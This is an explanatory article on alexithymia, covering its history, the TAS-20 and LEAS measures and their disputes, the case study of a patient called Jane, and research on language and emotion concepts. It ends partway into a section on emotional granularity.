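# Alexithymia: having emotion concepts without applying them to one's own feelings

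## Alexithymia and the difference between having a concept and applying it to oneself

Alexithymia is a personality trait marked by difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings and by a focus on external events. Everyone has it to some degree. Psychologists and psychiatrists have studied it for over fifty years, at first in patients with physical illnesses and later also in the general population, autistic people and people with brain injuries.

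A person high in alexithymia may be able to explain what sadness is, say that it usually follows a loss, and see it in a friend, yet not know on the evening after a funeral whether she is sad. She seems to have the concept of sadness but not to apply it to herself. An *emotion concept* is knowledge of a kind of emotion: its usual causes, bodily signs, expressions and effects on action. *Self-application* is judging that one is in the state a concept picks out, as in "I am angry". Researchers disagree about how often people with alexithymia have intact emotion concepts.

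### Origin and definition

The idea of alexithymia came from psychosomatic medicine, which looked for psychological causes of bodily disease. In the 1940s the psychoanalyst Franz Alexander and his colleagues proposed that each of seven disorders, including asthma and hypertension, was associated with a specific unconscious conflict. In the 1960s John Nemiah and Peter Sifneos, two psychiatrists at Harvard, set out to test this by interviewing patients with those disorders. According to *Affective agnosia* (Lane, Weihs and colleagues, 2015), the patients did not seem to be keeping painful feelings out of mind in the way Alexander's theory required. Nemiah and Sifneos concluded that the patients' basic human ability to experience feelings was weak or absent. In 1972 Sifneos named the condition from his native Greek: *a* (lack), *lexis* (word), *thymos* (emotion).

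The term is still used, but the link with "psychosomatic" diseases in particular is less well supported. *Alexithymia in medical patients referred to a consultation/liaison service* reported alexithymia in 22 of 73 medical patients, but this small study did not support the idea that it is prevalent among patients with a psychosomatic diagnosis.

The name itself has caused trouble, because it suggests a shortage of vocabulary and nothing more. Luminet and Nielson (2024), in *Alexithymia*, a review of the field, find strong agreement on at least three facets:

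- Difficulty identifying feelings. Under stress a person cannot tell whether she is angry, afraid or anxious, and mainly notices a general distress. She may also have trouble telling a feeling from a bodily sensation.
- Difficulty describing feelings to other people.
- Externally oriented thinking, a style of thought that stays with outward detail (the weather, say) at the expense of inner events.

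Some researchers include a poor fantasy life in the definition of alexithymia, as early clinicians thought it central. Others leave it out, partly because some studies have found that people with alexithymia fantasise more, although the theory predicted they would fantasise less.

The early literature described alexithymia as an inability to understand and process emotions. Luminet and Nielson report a clear consensus today that "difficulty" is the better word, and that the facets of alexithymia vary along a continuum. One reason for the change is that interventions can lower people's scores, which would be hard to explain if the capacity were simply missing. Two people with the same overall score may also differ in that one mostly has trouble identifying her feelings, while the other is mostly uninterested in them.

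### The Toronto scale

Much of the evidence comes from a self-report questionnaire, the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale (TAS-20). People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Seven statements concern identifying feelings, five concern describing them, and eight concern the external style of thinking. *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder* gives examples such as "I have feelings that I can't quite identify" and "I am often puzzled by sensations in my body".

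Totals range from 20 to 100. According to *The Mediating Effect of Alexithymia*, a total below 52 on the English version indicates no alexithymia, a total above 60 indicates a high degree of it, and totals in between are uncertain. A person who chose the neutral 3 for every statement would score 60, and moving one answer a single step in the alexithymic direction would bring her to 61, above the cut-off. Someone can therefore score in the high range without describing herself as strikingly cut off from her feelings.

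Estimates of how common high alexithymia is vary with the sample. *Investigating alexithymia in autism* pooled nine studies that used the cut-off of 61 and found high alexithymia in about 5% of non-autistic participants (0% to 20% in individual studies) and about 50% of autistic participants. In *Factors associated with alexithymia among the Lebanese population*, 20.8% of 789 respondents scored as alexithymic and a further 28.8% as possibly so. Outside the autistic samples, these figures suggest a rate somewhere between one adult in twenty and one in five. Part of the gap may come from the instrument, since Luminet and Nielson cite a meta-analysis in which the TAS-20 did not perform equivalently across translations.

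### The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale

Richard Lane, a psychiatrist at the University of Arizona, and his colleagues wanted people to display the ability instead of rating themselves on it. In their Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS), a respondent reads twenty scenes of two to four sentences, each involving herself and one other person. She writes how she would feel and how the other person would feel. The only instruction is to use the word "feel". Raters score the answers with a glossary of words, as Lane and Smith (2021) describe in *Levels of Emotional Awareness*.

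| Score | What the answer contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A thought, with no word for a feeling | justified, attentive |
| 1 | A bodily sensation | sick, dizzy |
| 2 | An urge to act, or a plain good or bad | like punching a wall; bad |
| 3 | One specific emotion | sad |
| 4 | Two or more specific emotions for one person | sad and disappointed |
| 5 | Two or more for each person, and the two descriptions differ | self: sad and angry; other: happy and relieved |

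Raters score the self and other halves of each answer separately from 0 to 4, according to the highest level each half reaches, regardless of length. The scene's score is the higher of the two, or 5 if both halves reach 4 and a reader can tell the two descriptions apart. The maximum across twenty scenes is 100.

In an invented scene, you and a friend have applied for the same job, and she phones to say she got it. A respondent writes, "I would feel disappointed, and ashamed that I had told everyone about it. She would feel happy and relieved." The respondent's own half contains two specific emotions and scores 4. The friend's half also scores 4, and because the emotion words differ, the scene scores 5. If the respondent had written "I would feel sick. She would feel good", the halves would score 1 and 2, and the scene would score 2. "We would both feel sad and disappointed" scores 4 for each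 half but only 4 overall, because the answer does not distinguish between the two people.

Trained raters agree closely on such scores, with correlations between raters of 0.81 to 0.97 for the full scale in the studies that Lane and Smith list. But raters do not judge whether an answer fits the situation. Someone who wrote that she would feel happy and excited at losing the job, while her friend would feel sad and afraid at getting it, would also earn a 5. Lane and Smith accept this, and take the scale to measure how finely a person distinguishes emotions and how readily she thinks in terms of them without prompting. Scores rise when researchers offer people an incentive to try their hardest, so a low score can come from either a habit of not attending to emotions or a lack of concepts.

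The scale also concerns anticipated feelings, since the respondent only imagines losing a job to her friend. A person who had learned from novels and other people's conversation how people tend to feel in such situations could do well on the LEAS without being any better at telling what she felt when one happened to her.

### Objections to the Toronto scale

Lane and colleagues object that the TAS-20 can identify people with severe alexithymia only if those people know they have trouble knowing their feelings and report it accurately. A person who had never noticed anything missing might deny every statement about such trouble. Someone with a rich, complicated emotional life could well agree that it is hard to find the right words for their feelings.

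In a study of psychiatric inpatients, raters who didn't know the patients' TAS-20 scores watched videotaped interviews and counted the emotions the patients expressed. Patients who rated themselves as worse at describing their emotions expressed more of them. This raises some doubt about whether the scale measures that difficulty, although the count doesn't show whether the patients had named their own states correctly.

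Clinicians can also assess alexithymia by structured interview, and Luminet and Nielson report that interview totals agree well with TAS-20 totals. This only partly answers the worry about self-report, because an interviewer also depends on what the person can tell her. The LEAS and the TAS-20 barely agree. Lane and colleagues give a correlation of around −0.20, so the two measures share about 4% of their variance. The correlation is negative because a high LEAS score means more emotional awareness, while a high TAS-20 score means more alexithymia. A result about "people with alexithymia" may therefore depend on which instrument the researchers used to identify them.

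A second criticism is that the TAS-20 partly measures how distressed people are. Scores rise with self-reported anxiety and depression, which is odd if the trait includes trouble noticing such states. Researchers have debated this mainly using factor analysis, which groups questionnaire answers by how they vary together. A "loading" measures how strongly a set of answers belongs to a group. Preece and colleagues found in several samples that the identifying-feelings subscale belonged with both alexithymia and distress. In one sample, its loadings on the two were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46.

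Bagby, Mortezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminant Validity of the 20-Item Toronto Alexithymia Scale*, failed to reproduce this in 681 American adults. The subscale loaded at 0.86 on one factor and at only 0.05 on a separate distress factor. But the depression, anxiety and stress scales also loaded on the first factor, at about 0.65, so that factor, which they call general emotional dysfunction, doesn't reflect alexithymia alone. They therefore found that identifying feelings has little to do with the distress that remains after accounting for this general factor. Both sides have a stake in the question, since Bagby and his co-author Graeme Taylor helped to develop the TAS-20 and Lane helped to develop the LEAS.

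In a follow-up with 661 people from the same sample, Mortezaei, McIntyre and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Discriminant Validity of the 20-Item Toronto Alexithymia Scale*, tested whether the TAS-20 predicts anything that distress does not. With depression, anxiety and stress already in the model, the three subscales explained a further 11% of the variance in a measure of general trouble managing emotions, and 2 to 3% in people's ways of thinking about bad events. The 11% should be discounted somewhat, because that measure has subscales for lack of emotional awareness and lack of emotional clarity, which are close to alexithymia itself. The TAS-20 subscale for identifying feelings lost the most predictive power once distress was in the model.

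That last result matters for self-application because identifying feelings is the facet closest to it. But distress does not account for the whole score. Luminet and Nielson describe outpatients on medication for depression whose depression and alexithymia both fell, though neither change explained the other. More generally, people tend to keep their rank relative to one another even as their scores change. A TAS-20 score is best read as a rough measure of a lasting trait, partly affected by current distress.

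### Four abilities

"Knowing about emotions" covers several things that a person can do, and later cases pull them apart. Suppose that the emotion is anger.

A person can *explain the word* "anger" by saying that people feel it when someone wrongs or thwarts them, that it makes the face hot and the voice loud, and that it inclines them to hit back. She can *recognise the emotion in another person*, from a colleague's clipped tone or set jaw. She can *work out what she ought to feel*, reasoning that her employer has passed her over unfairly and that people usually respond to this with anger. And she can *tell what she feels now*, judging that she is angry and not merely tired or hungry.

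A person can work out what she ought to feel from her situation, without any information about her present state, just as she can for a character in a play. This is easy to mistake for telling what she does feel, because both end in a sentence such as "I'd be angry" or "I'm angry". A woman known as Jane knew what she should feel, but that alone does not show whether she could find the feeling in herself.

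Neither standard instrument directly tests whether people can tell what they currently feel. On the TAS-20, people rate how well they generally do this. On the LEAS, they draw on their emotion vocabulary and their sense of which emotions fit a situation. Tests of recognising emotion in others measure a different ability, and Lane and Smith report that scores on them correlate only weakly with LEAS scores. The weak correlation is consistent with some people being good at one and bad at the other, but it does not prove that such people exist, because measurement error also weakens correlations.

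The abilities may instead fail together. Luminet and Nielson describe a "language hypothesis", on which alexithymia begins with poorly formed emotion concepts. If so, a woman who cannot say whether she is angry or afraid does not clearly understand the difference, and there is less need to explain why she would fail to apply an intact concept to herself. In support, they cite a review in which 15 of 16 studies found some language deficit among people with alexithymia, at least where the material was emotional. But someone who has the concepts and is slow to retrieve them could also have trouble with emotional language, so the review does not establish that the concepts are poorly formed.

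### The body and awareness

Identifying what one feels now seems to require information about one's own condition, while explaining an emotion word does not. Some of this information presumably comes from *interoception*, the perception of one's own bodily state, including heartbeat, hunger and tension. Many researchers have therefore suspected that people with alexithymia perceive their bodies poorly. Luminet and Nielson find that the evidence leans that way, though correlations vary in size and even direction between studies. They warn that doubts about the tests of interoception rule out strong conclusions for now.

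One of the TAS-20 statements, quoted above, is about being puzzled by bodily sensations, so some of the scale's correlation with questionnaires about the body may come from shared wording. Good interoception also wouldn't be enough by itself to recognize an emotion, because a man may notice accurately that his heart is racing and attribute it to coffee rather than to an emotion.

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if one represents oneself as being in it. If that is right, when a sad person fails to represent herself as sad, a failure that Lane calls affective agnosia, her sadness may be unconscious as well as unlabeled.

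## Jane: a woman who knew what she should feel

In *The importance of identifying underlying process abnormalities in alexithymia* (2019), Smith, Kaszniak and colleagues described a 54-year-old woman they called Jane, who came to a psychiatry clinic at the University of Arizona because she did not feel emotions. She could say what she ought to have felt on a given occasion, and she did very well on tests of recognising emotions in other people. Jane looks like a good candidate for someone who has emotion concepts but does not apply them to herself.

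### Her history and the interview

Jane was married with two adult daughters and worked as a manager in health care. She had long thought of herself as "an emotional eunuch". She said she had felt nothing at a relative's funeral or at her daughter's college graduation, and had never been excited about anything. She told her interviewers, "I used to just fake everything". She had tried to be glad or concerned when she thought she was supposed to be.

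Some episodes in her life look emotional from the outside. In her twenties, after she started taking the contraceptive pill, she had spells of crying and moodiness. She blamed the hormones and did not think she had been sad. Four years before the study, she moved out of the family home during a marital separation. She said she was not upset as she drove the moving van, but she developed an upset stomach and began to sweat. She went to an emergency room and later spent a week in a psychiatric unit with a diagnosis of depression. Her therapist told her that she had emotions but didn't recognise them.

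Smith and colleagues gave her a structured diagnostic interview, and she did not meet the criteria for current or past major depression. This is weaker evidence than it would be for most people, because the interview relies partly on a person's reports of her own mood.

Richard Lane and a clinical psychologist then interviewed her about her emotional life. When she spoke of the lack of closeness in her marriage, her eyes filled with tears. She said she was neither upset nor sad, and that her eyes simply "do this" sometimes. She had noticed her face moving ("My jaw jiggles") and said she had no control over her red eyes. So she noticed several outward signs of sadness but did not judge that she was sad.

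Jane thought her brain was triggering the tears without making her aware that she was sad. She compared this to blindsight, in which people with damage to visual areas of the brain respond to things they say they cannot see. A psychiatrist had told her the year before that she had alexithymia, and when she looked the word up, she found the comparison in a paper by Lane. Her explanation is therefore not independent support for his theory.

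Some of her other answers also followed the interviewer's lead. For example, the doctor asked whether she had feelings she could not put into words, or had none and drew a blank, and she replied that she drew a blank. Her denial of sadness is more convincing because she was disagreeing with the doctor, who was suggesting that she did feel something.

Jane died by suicide about three months after the study.

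### Her scores

Smith and colleagues compared Jane's scores with published or earlier norms. The last column shows how many standard deviations each score is from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of people fall within two standard deviations of the average.

| Measure | Jane | Average (standard deviation) | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-20, total | 77 | 44.2 (11.2) | +2.9 |
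| – difficulty identifying feelings | 23 | 14.5 (5.2) | +1.6 |
| – difficulty describing feelings | 21 | 12.0 (4.2) | +2.2 |
| – externally oriented thinking | 33 | 17.9 (4.7) | +3.2 |
| LEAS, total | 42 | 64.3 (10.2) | −2.2 |
| – self | 22 | no norm | |
| – other person | 36 | no norm | |
| Perception of Affect Task | 95% | 87% (10) | +0.8 |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes | 34 of 36 | 26.4 (3.2) | +2.4 |

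Scores on the TAS-20 and the LEAS usually agree poorly, but Jane's are far towards the alexithymic end on both. Oddly, difficulty identifying feelings, the facet closest to her complaint, is the least extreme of her three TAS-20 subscales. The items' wording may explain this, since a person who believes she has no feelings has little reason to agree that she has "feelings that I can't quite identify".

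The two tests at the bottom of the table measure recognition of emotion in other people. The Perception of Affect Task has four parts of 35 items each, covering happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise, disgust and a neutral state:

- The person reads a sentence, such as "Several relatives gather at a funeral", and picks the emotion word that fits the people in it.
- She sees a photograph of a face and picks the word.
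- She reads the sentence and picks the face.
- She sees the face and picks a matching scene from photographs that show no faces, for instance one of somebody being attacked.

In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, a person sees only the eye region of a face and chooses which of four words, such as "alarmed" or "bewildered", best describes the state of mind it shows. Jane got 34 of the 36 items right, compared with the roughly 9 expected from guessing.

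These results confirm much of what Jane claimed to know. She could match emotions to the situations that usually cause them and to the faces that express them. But an emotion concept also includes the emotion's bodily signs and its effects on action, and nobody tested whether she knew those, such as what fear does to the stomach or what anger makes people want to do.

On the LEAS, Jane scored 22 for herself, an average of 1.1 per scene, which is about the level of a bodily sensation. She scored 36 for the other person, an average of 1.8, just below the level of a plain "good" or "bad". Smith and colleagues point out that she did better for others than for herself, but without norms for the two halves it is hard to say how unusual the gap is. Even for other people, she seldom produced a specific emotion word.

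This contrasts markedly with her near-perfect recognition scores. The recognition tests supplied the possible answers, while on the LEAS she had to think of the words herself. Jane evidently knew what "sad" and "afraid" meant when she saw them on a list, but she did not readily use such words to describe a situation, whether it involved her or someone else. Her difficulty may therefore lie partly in how rarely she thought in terms of emotions, as well as in applying them to herself.

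Jane's scores on two further questionnaires suggest that she may have been defending herself against distress. She scored 22 out of 33 on the Marlowe-Crowne Scale, which measures how far people present themselves in an unrealistically good light. On a short version of the Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale, which asks about consciously felt distress, she scored only 3 out of 20. Psychologists call this combination a repressive coping style, and her scores met the strictest standard for it in the literature. A repressor might deny sadness because she avoids thinking about it, even though she could recognise it if she attended to it.

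This doesn't fit neatly with the usual view of alexithymia as a deficit, and Smith and colleagues suggest she may have had both. The anxiety score also has a simpler explanation, since someone who doesn't recognise her own emotions will report little anxiety whether or not she is defensive. The case for repression therefore rests mainly on the Marlowe-Crowne result. It also seems strange that someone bent on making a good impression would seek out psychiatrists and tell them she felt nothing at a funeral.

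### The picture-viewing task

To find out how Jane's body responded, Smith and colleagues showed her 24 photographs from a standard set that researchers use to provoke emotion: eight pleasant, eight neutral and eight unpleasant. Twenty-two people of similar age without psychiatric disorders did the same task. Each person viewed each image for six seconds, then rated it for valence, from extremely negative (1) to extremely positive (9), and for arousal, from calm (1) to excited (9).

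Meanwhile, sensors on two fingers recorded skin conductance, a common measure of bodily arousal that increases with slight sweating. Other sensors recorded activity in the corrugator muscles, which draw the brows into a frown, and the zygomatic muscles, which pull the mouth into a smile.

| Average response | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence rating: Jane | 5.75 | 5.00 | 4.13 |
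| Valence rating: controls | 6.48 | 5.01 | 2.42 |
| Arousal rating: Jane | 2.13 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Arousal rating: controls | 4.25 | 3.22 | 5.81 |
| Skin response (microsiemens): Jane | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Skin response (microsiemens): controls | 0.170 | 0.094 | 0.170 |

Smith and colleagues describe Jane's valence ratings as broadly comparable to the controls'. She put the three kinds of image in the right order, but her average ratings for pleasant and unpleasant images were only 1.6 points apart, compared with 4.1 for the controls.

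These ratings also may not reflect anything she felt. A viewer can tell from the content of a photograph that people find it unpleasant, much as Jane knew that people are sad at funerals. *Testing Emotional Awareness, Alexithymia, And Psychophysiology In A Rare Patient*, the researchers' summary for general readers in Science Trends, describes her as recognising whether the pictures were pleasant or unpleasant, which requires no feeling. But she could have worked out conventional arousal ratings in the same way, and instead she rated even the unpleasant images close to calm. This suggests that she was trying to report her own reaction, at least on that scale.

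Jane's skin responses were, on average, about a tenth to a thirtieth the size of the controls'. The researchers counted only responses of at least 0.03 microsiemens. If they included images without a response as zeros, her average for the eight unpleasant images is so low that she could have responded to at most one of them.

Jane's skin responses were very small, but they don't show that she was unusual, because the controls varied so much that several of them may have reacted just as little. For unpleasant images, the controls' standard deviation was 0.31, nearly twice their average, so Jane was only about half a standard deviation below the average. Someone with no skin response at all would have scored almost the same as Jane. Her arousal ratings are better evidence that she was unusual, since for unpleasant images they were two standard deviations below the controls' average.

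Medication is another possible influence. Jane was taking 40 mg of fluoxetine (Prozac) a day at the time. She insisted that drugs of this type had not dulled her emotions and that she had been this way all her life. But she could report only what she felt, and she had no way of knowing how the drugs affected her skin responses. Smith and colleagues report no measurements of those responses from when she was off the drug.

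The facial recordings gave mixed results. Her left brow muscle tensed at unpleasant images, as the controls' did, but the right one responded weakly, and its response hardly differed between kinds of image. Her left smile muscle responded to pleasant images about as much as theirs, but it responded even more to neutral ones. There were only eight images of each kind, so some of this is probably noise, and Smith and colleagues also call the pattern noisy.

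Nobody can check these comparisons more closely, because the researchers lost the controls' raw data after computing the first results. For most of the facial measures, they could not say how much the controls had varied.

### The three-process model

Smith and colleagues interpret Jane's results with a model that divides an emotional episode into three processes. *The Three-Process Model of Implicit and Explicit Emotion* (Smith, 2020) illustrates the model with a worker who thinks her colleagues excluded her from lunch because they dislike her.

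The first process *generates a response*. The worker's brain automatically evaluates whether she expected the event, whether it frustrates her goals, whether she can do anything about it and who is responsible. If it was unexpected, unwelcome, open to change and the colleagues' fault, her body may prepare for a confrontation. Her attention, memory and readiness to act also change.

The second process *represents the response*. At a perceptual level, her brain registers bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat. At a conceptual level, it finds the emotion concept that best fits both those changes and the situation, in this case probably anger. The same heartbeat might count as fear if she were facing a dangerous animal.

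The third process *directs attention*, which helps to determine what becomes conscious. The case report calls it cognitive control, and Smith's later chapter calls it conscious access. Many representations compete, and strong signals and current goals favour some over others. The worker might become aware that her heart is racing while the representation "anger" stays unconscious, though that representation could still affect what she does.

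A fault in any of these processes could leave a person unable to say what she feels. If her body hardly responds, there is little to recognise. If it responds but her brain does not connect the sensations with an emotion concept, she may mistake them for something else. Smith, Killgore and Lane (2017), in *The Structure of Emotional Experience and Its Relation to Trait Emotional Awareness*, give the example of someone who does not recognise a stomach pain as part of sadness and seeks medical treatment for it. If she has learned to direct her attention away from her feelings, she may seldom become aware of them even though her brain represents them correctly.

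### Where Jane's fault lay

Smith and colleagues attribute Jane's difficulty mainly to a problem generating emotional responses, particularly arousal. Her recognition scores and her remarks about what she should feel suggested to them that her emotion concepts were largely intact. Her valence ratings suggested that she could represent pleasant and unpleasant states. But her arousal was plainly low, both when measured at her skin and in her own ratings. They conclude that she had only fragments of a normal emotional response, too little for her to recognise an emotion. They compare her to someone who fails to recognise a table because the picture shows only one corner of it.

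This would explain how a person with a sound concept and the ability to apply it might still not apply it to herself. She would have too little to apply it to. Smith and colleagues call their interpretation preliminary, and some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with it.

Jane's tears in the interview are one difficulty for Smith and colleagues' account. Her body did produce a response, which an observer could see and she had noticed herself. Most people with wet eyes, a trembling jaw and an unhappy marriage to talk about would have enough evidence to recognise that they were sad. Smith and colleagues can reply that the response still lacked arousal, but they did not measure her skin conductance while she was crying. The day she moved out is another difficulty. She sweated and her stomach was upset, although the sweating could have come from the work of moving. If these were emotional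 reactions, her body was capable of considerable arousal, and she failed to recognise what it meant.

The researchers' terms reflect this uncertainty. A later chapter by Smith, Guendel and Lane in *Neurobiology of emotions* cites Jane as evidence for a fault in generation, but describes her as having affective agnosia, which is a failure of representation. The same chapter finds that brain-imaging studies of people with low emotional awareness mostly point to a fault in representation. The two faults could also be connected, since Smith and colleagues suggest that someone who has only ever had incomplete reactions may never fully learn what emotions feel like in the body. If so, Jane's concepts, which seemed intact on the recognition tests, would have lacked some of the knowledge of bodily feelings she needed to judge her own state.

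Smith and colleagues did not measure Jane's interoceptive accuracy, which would have helped to choose between these accounts. If she perceived her body well, her low arousal ratings were probably correct, and her body was hardly reacting. If she perceived it badly, she might have missed reactions that did occur. Her remarks about her jaw, her stomach and her sweating show that she noticed at least some bodily changes, which counts against a general insensitivity to her body.

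Jane did sometimes apply emotion concepts to herself. She said that as a teenager she could not eat on dates because she was too nervous and would vomit. She was relieved to learn that her condition had a name, and exercise bored her. Smith and colleagues think her idea of an "emotion" may have been too narrow to include boredom and relief, which felt too "cold" to count. They admit that this does not explain the nervousness well, since it is hardly a cold state. She may have inferred that she was nervous from the vomiting, as an observer could have.

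If her idea of emotion was too narrow, then when she said she had no emotions, she was partly mistaken about which states the word covers, and she was less cut off from her feelings than she believed. But this doesn't explain why she said no in the interview when the doctor asked her specifically whether she felt upset or sad.

Smith and colleagues consider Jane unusual even among people with severe alexithymia, because earlier studies had generally linked the trait to poorer recognition of emotions in others and to weaker emotion concepts. Earlier studies had also not found abnormal facial-muscle responses in alexithymia. Her case is good evidence that a person can recognise sadness in others very well and still deny feeling sad when she has tears in her eyes, but it doesn't show how many people with alexithymia are like her.

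## Tests of emotion words and of recognising emotions in others

Researchers have tested groups of people high in alexithymia on what emotion words mean and on what other people feel. A poor score can have several explanations. One person might lack the concept of resentment, for example, and not know how it differs from other bad moods. Another might have only a coarse concept, knowing that resentment is unpleasant and directed at people, but not that it involves a sense of unfair treatment. A third might have the full concept but fail to activate it. When her sister inherits the family house, the word "resentment" doesn't come to mind, though she would pick it at once from a list.

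None of these people would readily say "I resent my sister." But someone with no concept of resentment, or only a coarse one, would also struggle to understand a resentful friend. She therefore doesn't fit the description of someone who has the concept but fails to apply it to herself.

### How weak language could cause alexithymia

In 2019, Hobson, Brewer and colleagues proposed in *The role of language in alexithymia* that impaired language is one cause of alexithymia. Their reasoning starts with how children learn emotion words. A girl may hear "angry" when someone has stolen a friend's toy, when her father scolds her, and when she is screaming on the floor herself. These scenes look and sound different, but the shared word helps her see that they belong together. If she is slow to learn words, she may never sort her unpleasant states into kinds such as anger, fear and sadness.

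This account comes from constructionist theories, according to which people build their emotions by applying learned concepts to vague states of pleasure, displeasure and arousal. According to nativist theories, everyone has a few basic emotions, including anger, as a result of evolution. Hobson and colleagues argue that their hypothesis is compatible with both views, because even if anger is innate, a child still has to learn how it connects with thoughts and actions, and language helps her do so.

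Weak language could also raise someone's alexithymia score without affecting her emotion concepts, because she has trouble describing things. Hobson and colleagues consider children whose schooling is in a foreign language. Such a child may be unable to tell her teacher how she feels, but she has the concepts and nobody would call her alexithymic. The TAS-20 doesn't separate these cases well, because its items cover difficulty finding the right words for feelings but not difficulty finding words for anything else.

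Hobson and colleagues propose several routes to alexithymia, including poor language and poor interoception. High alexithymia is common in people with eating disorders, for example, but these people do better than the general population on a standard reading test, so weak language is an unlikely cause in their case. The two routes may also interact. A parent who says "You must be hungry" is teaching a child to sort her bodily sensations, and a child with poor language may learn less from this. A child whose sensations are hard to tell apart also has nothing definite to attach the words to.

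One objection is that people with alexithymia also do worse on recognition tests without words, such as matching a face to a photograph of a scene. Hobson and colleagues reply that a person may have needed language to learn about emotions, even if she doesn't need it during the test. They add that people who have lost language through brain damage also do worse on supposedly non-verbal reasoning puzzles. This is a fair reply, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since language could then explain poor performance on almost any task.

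The hypothesis predicts that most people with impaired language will be more alexithymic than average, but that many people with alexithymia will have normal language. The best test is therefore to measure alexithymia in people with impaired language.

When Hobson and colleagues wrote, little evidence of this kind existed. Some studies following children over time had linked delayed speech with later alexithymia. Studies of deaf children offered indirect evidence. Deaf children born to hearing parents often lack the rich sign-language conversation that those born to deaf parents get from the start, and this may delay their language. Hearing-impaired children did worse than others at recognising emotions, but the gap disappeared when researchers adjusted for verbal ability. However, nobody had measured alexithymia in these children, and Hobson and colleagues consider such an adjustment inappropriate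 when the groups already differ in verbal ability.

### How closely language and alexithymia are related

In *Furthering the language hypothesis of alexithymia*, Lee, Murphy and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of 29 studies and divided the language tests into three kinds. A negative correlation means that people with more alexithymia did worse or used fewer emotion words.

| Kind of language | Examples of tasks | Studies | Correlation | 95% interval |
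|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural language | Naming pictures, following instructions, reading | 11 | −0.13 | −0.19 to −0.06 |
| Pragmatics (grasping what a speaker implies or feels) | Telling sarcasm from a white lie, naming the emotion in a sentence | 7 | −0.13 | −0.28 to 0.02 |
| Use of emotional language | Talking or writing freely about an upsetting event | 13 | −0.16 | −0.28 to −0.03 |
| All kinds together | | 29 | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |

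Two studies appear under both structural language and pragmatics. The differences between the three kinds were no larger than chance would produce. The interval for pragmatics includes zero, so the pragmatics studies alone don't establish a link.

A correlation of −0.14 is small. Its square is 0.02, so alexithymia and language share about 2% of their variance. If scores follow a bell curve, people whose alexithymia is two standard deviations above average (a TAS-20 score of about 67 on the norms used for Jane) would have language only 0.28 standard deviations below average, on average. Nearly four in ten of them would have better language than the average person. Luminet and Nielson's review cited 15 of 16 studies that found some language deficit, but that count doesn't show how slight the deficits were.

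Lee and colleagues point out that a small correlation could reflect a slight effect of language in everyone or a large effect in a few people. They favour the second reading, which their hypothesis predicts. But the correlation would also be small if language hardly mattered, so it gives the hypothesis little support. The samples may also have hidden a stronger link. In the studies that used the TAS-20, the average score was about 50, below even the uncertain range, which means that few participants can have been severely alexithymic.

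In studies that reported the facets of alexithymia separately, people with weaker structural language had more trouble identifying their feelings and a more external style of thinking, but not more trouble describing their feelings. If weak language raised scores only by making it hard to put things into words, it should have affected describing most. The pattern fits better with the idea that language affects the emotion concepts themselves, though it rests on very few studies.

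Only four of the studies compared people with and without impaired language, and in two of these the impairment followed a brain injury or stroke. On average, the people with impaired language were 0.58 standard deviations more alexithymic, a much larger difference than would be expected from the correlations. But the interval around this average ran from 0.08 to 1.08, and the results differed sharply between studies.

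The largest gap, more than one standard deviation, was in children with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning language. Their parents filled in the alexithymia questionnaire. Parents judge what a child understands about her feelings partly by what she says about them, so they may have mistaken a general trouble with talking for alexithymia. Young offenders, who answered the TAS-20 themselves, averaged 56.6 if they had a language disorder and 54.6 if they didn't, a small difference on a scale from 20 to 100.

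### Knowledge of emotion words

Tests of naming and reading emotions measure emotion concepts only indirectly. Wotschack and Klann-Delius (2013) examined the concepts more directly in interviews with 102 adults. They asked participants to define emotion words, describe emotional situations and tell stories from their own lives. The group high in alexithymia (average TAS-20 score 67.7) spontaneously used fewer emotion words than the group low in it (38.3), and a smaller general vocabulary did not account for the difference.

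Hobson and colleagues note, however, that how much the participants said overall could explain the difference in the number of emotion words. The same explanation could apply to a 1999 study by Roedema and Simons, who asked people to describe how emotional pictures made them feel. Someone who says little will use few emotion words even if she understands them well, and a short definition of grief can be a good one. A third study found that emotion words made up a smaller proportion of what people with alexithymia said. But emotion words are abstract, and these studies did not count other abstract words, such as "justice" or "luck", so the participants may have preferred concrete language in general.

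Lee and colleagues also found that people with more alexithymia used fewer positive emotion words (a correlation of −0.15) but more negative ones (0.21). A person who lacked emotion concepts, or never thought to use them, should use fewer of both. Lee and colleagues suggest that negative concepts may come to mind more easily in alexithymia. Distress could also explain the result, since anxious and depressed people tend to score higher on the TAS-20 and have more unpleasant feelings to talk about.

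How much people say affects their scores less when they only have to choose an answer. Lee and colleagues combined three studies, with 450 participants in all, that tested how accurately people could tell what emotion a sentence conveyed. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.26 with alexithymia (interval −0.34 to −0.17), which was stronger than the correlation for language in general. Most of the participants came from a 1996 study in which Richard Lane and colleagues gave 380 adults the sentence tasks from the Perception of Affect Task, on which Jane scored 95%. This is better evidence that people with alexithymia know less about emotions, because they did somewhat worse at matching emotion words to situations even though the test supplied the words.

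One of the other two studies found no such difference. Swart, Kortekaas and Aleman (2009), in *Dealing with Feelings*, screened 493 students with a questionnaire about how hard they find it to put feelings into words, then tested 16 who found it hard and 18 who found it easy. Two actors had recorded sentences in which the content conveyed one emotion and the tone of voice another, such as happy news in an angry voice. The students chose the emotion that matched the content in one task and the tone in another.

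The students who found it hard to put feelings into words were right about the content 87.5% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the others. For tone, the figures were 73% and 77%. Both differences could be due to chance. So these students, whom Swart and colleagues had selected for having "no words for feelings", could pick the right word for a feeling when someone else expressed it. But the study was small, and its results for content are compatible with a true gap of about six percentage points, so they don't contradict Lane's larger study.

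### Telling similar emotions apart

The sentence tasks use a few basic emotions, such as fear, anger and sadness. A person could do well on them with fairly coarse concepts, because situations such as a funeral and an insult are easy to tell apart. Psychologists use the term *emotional granularity* for the degree to which a person distinguishes between similar emotions.

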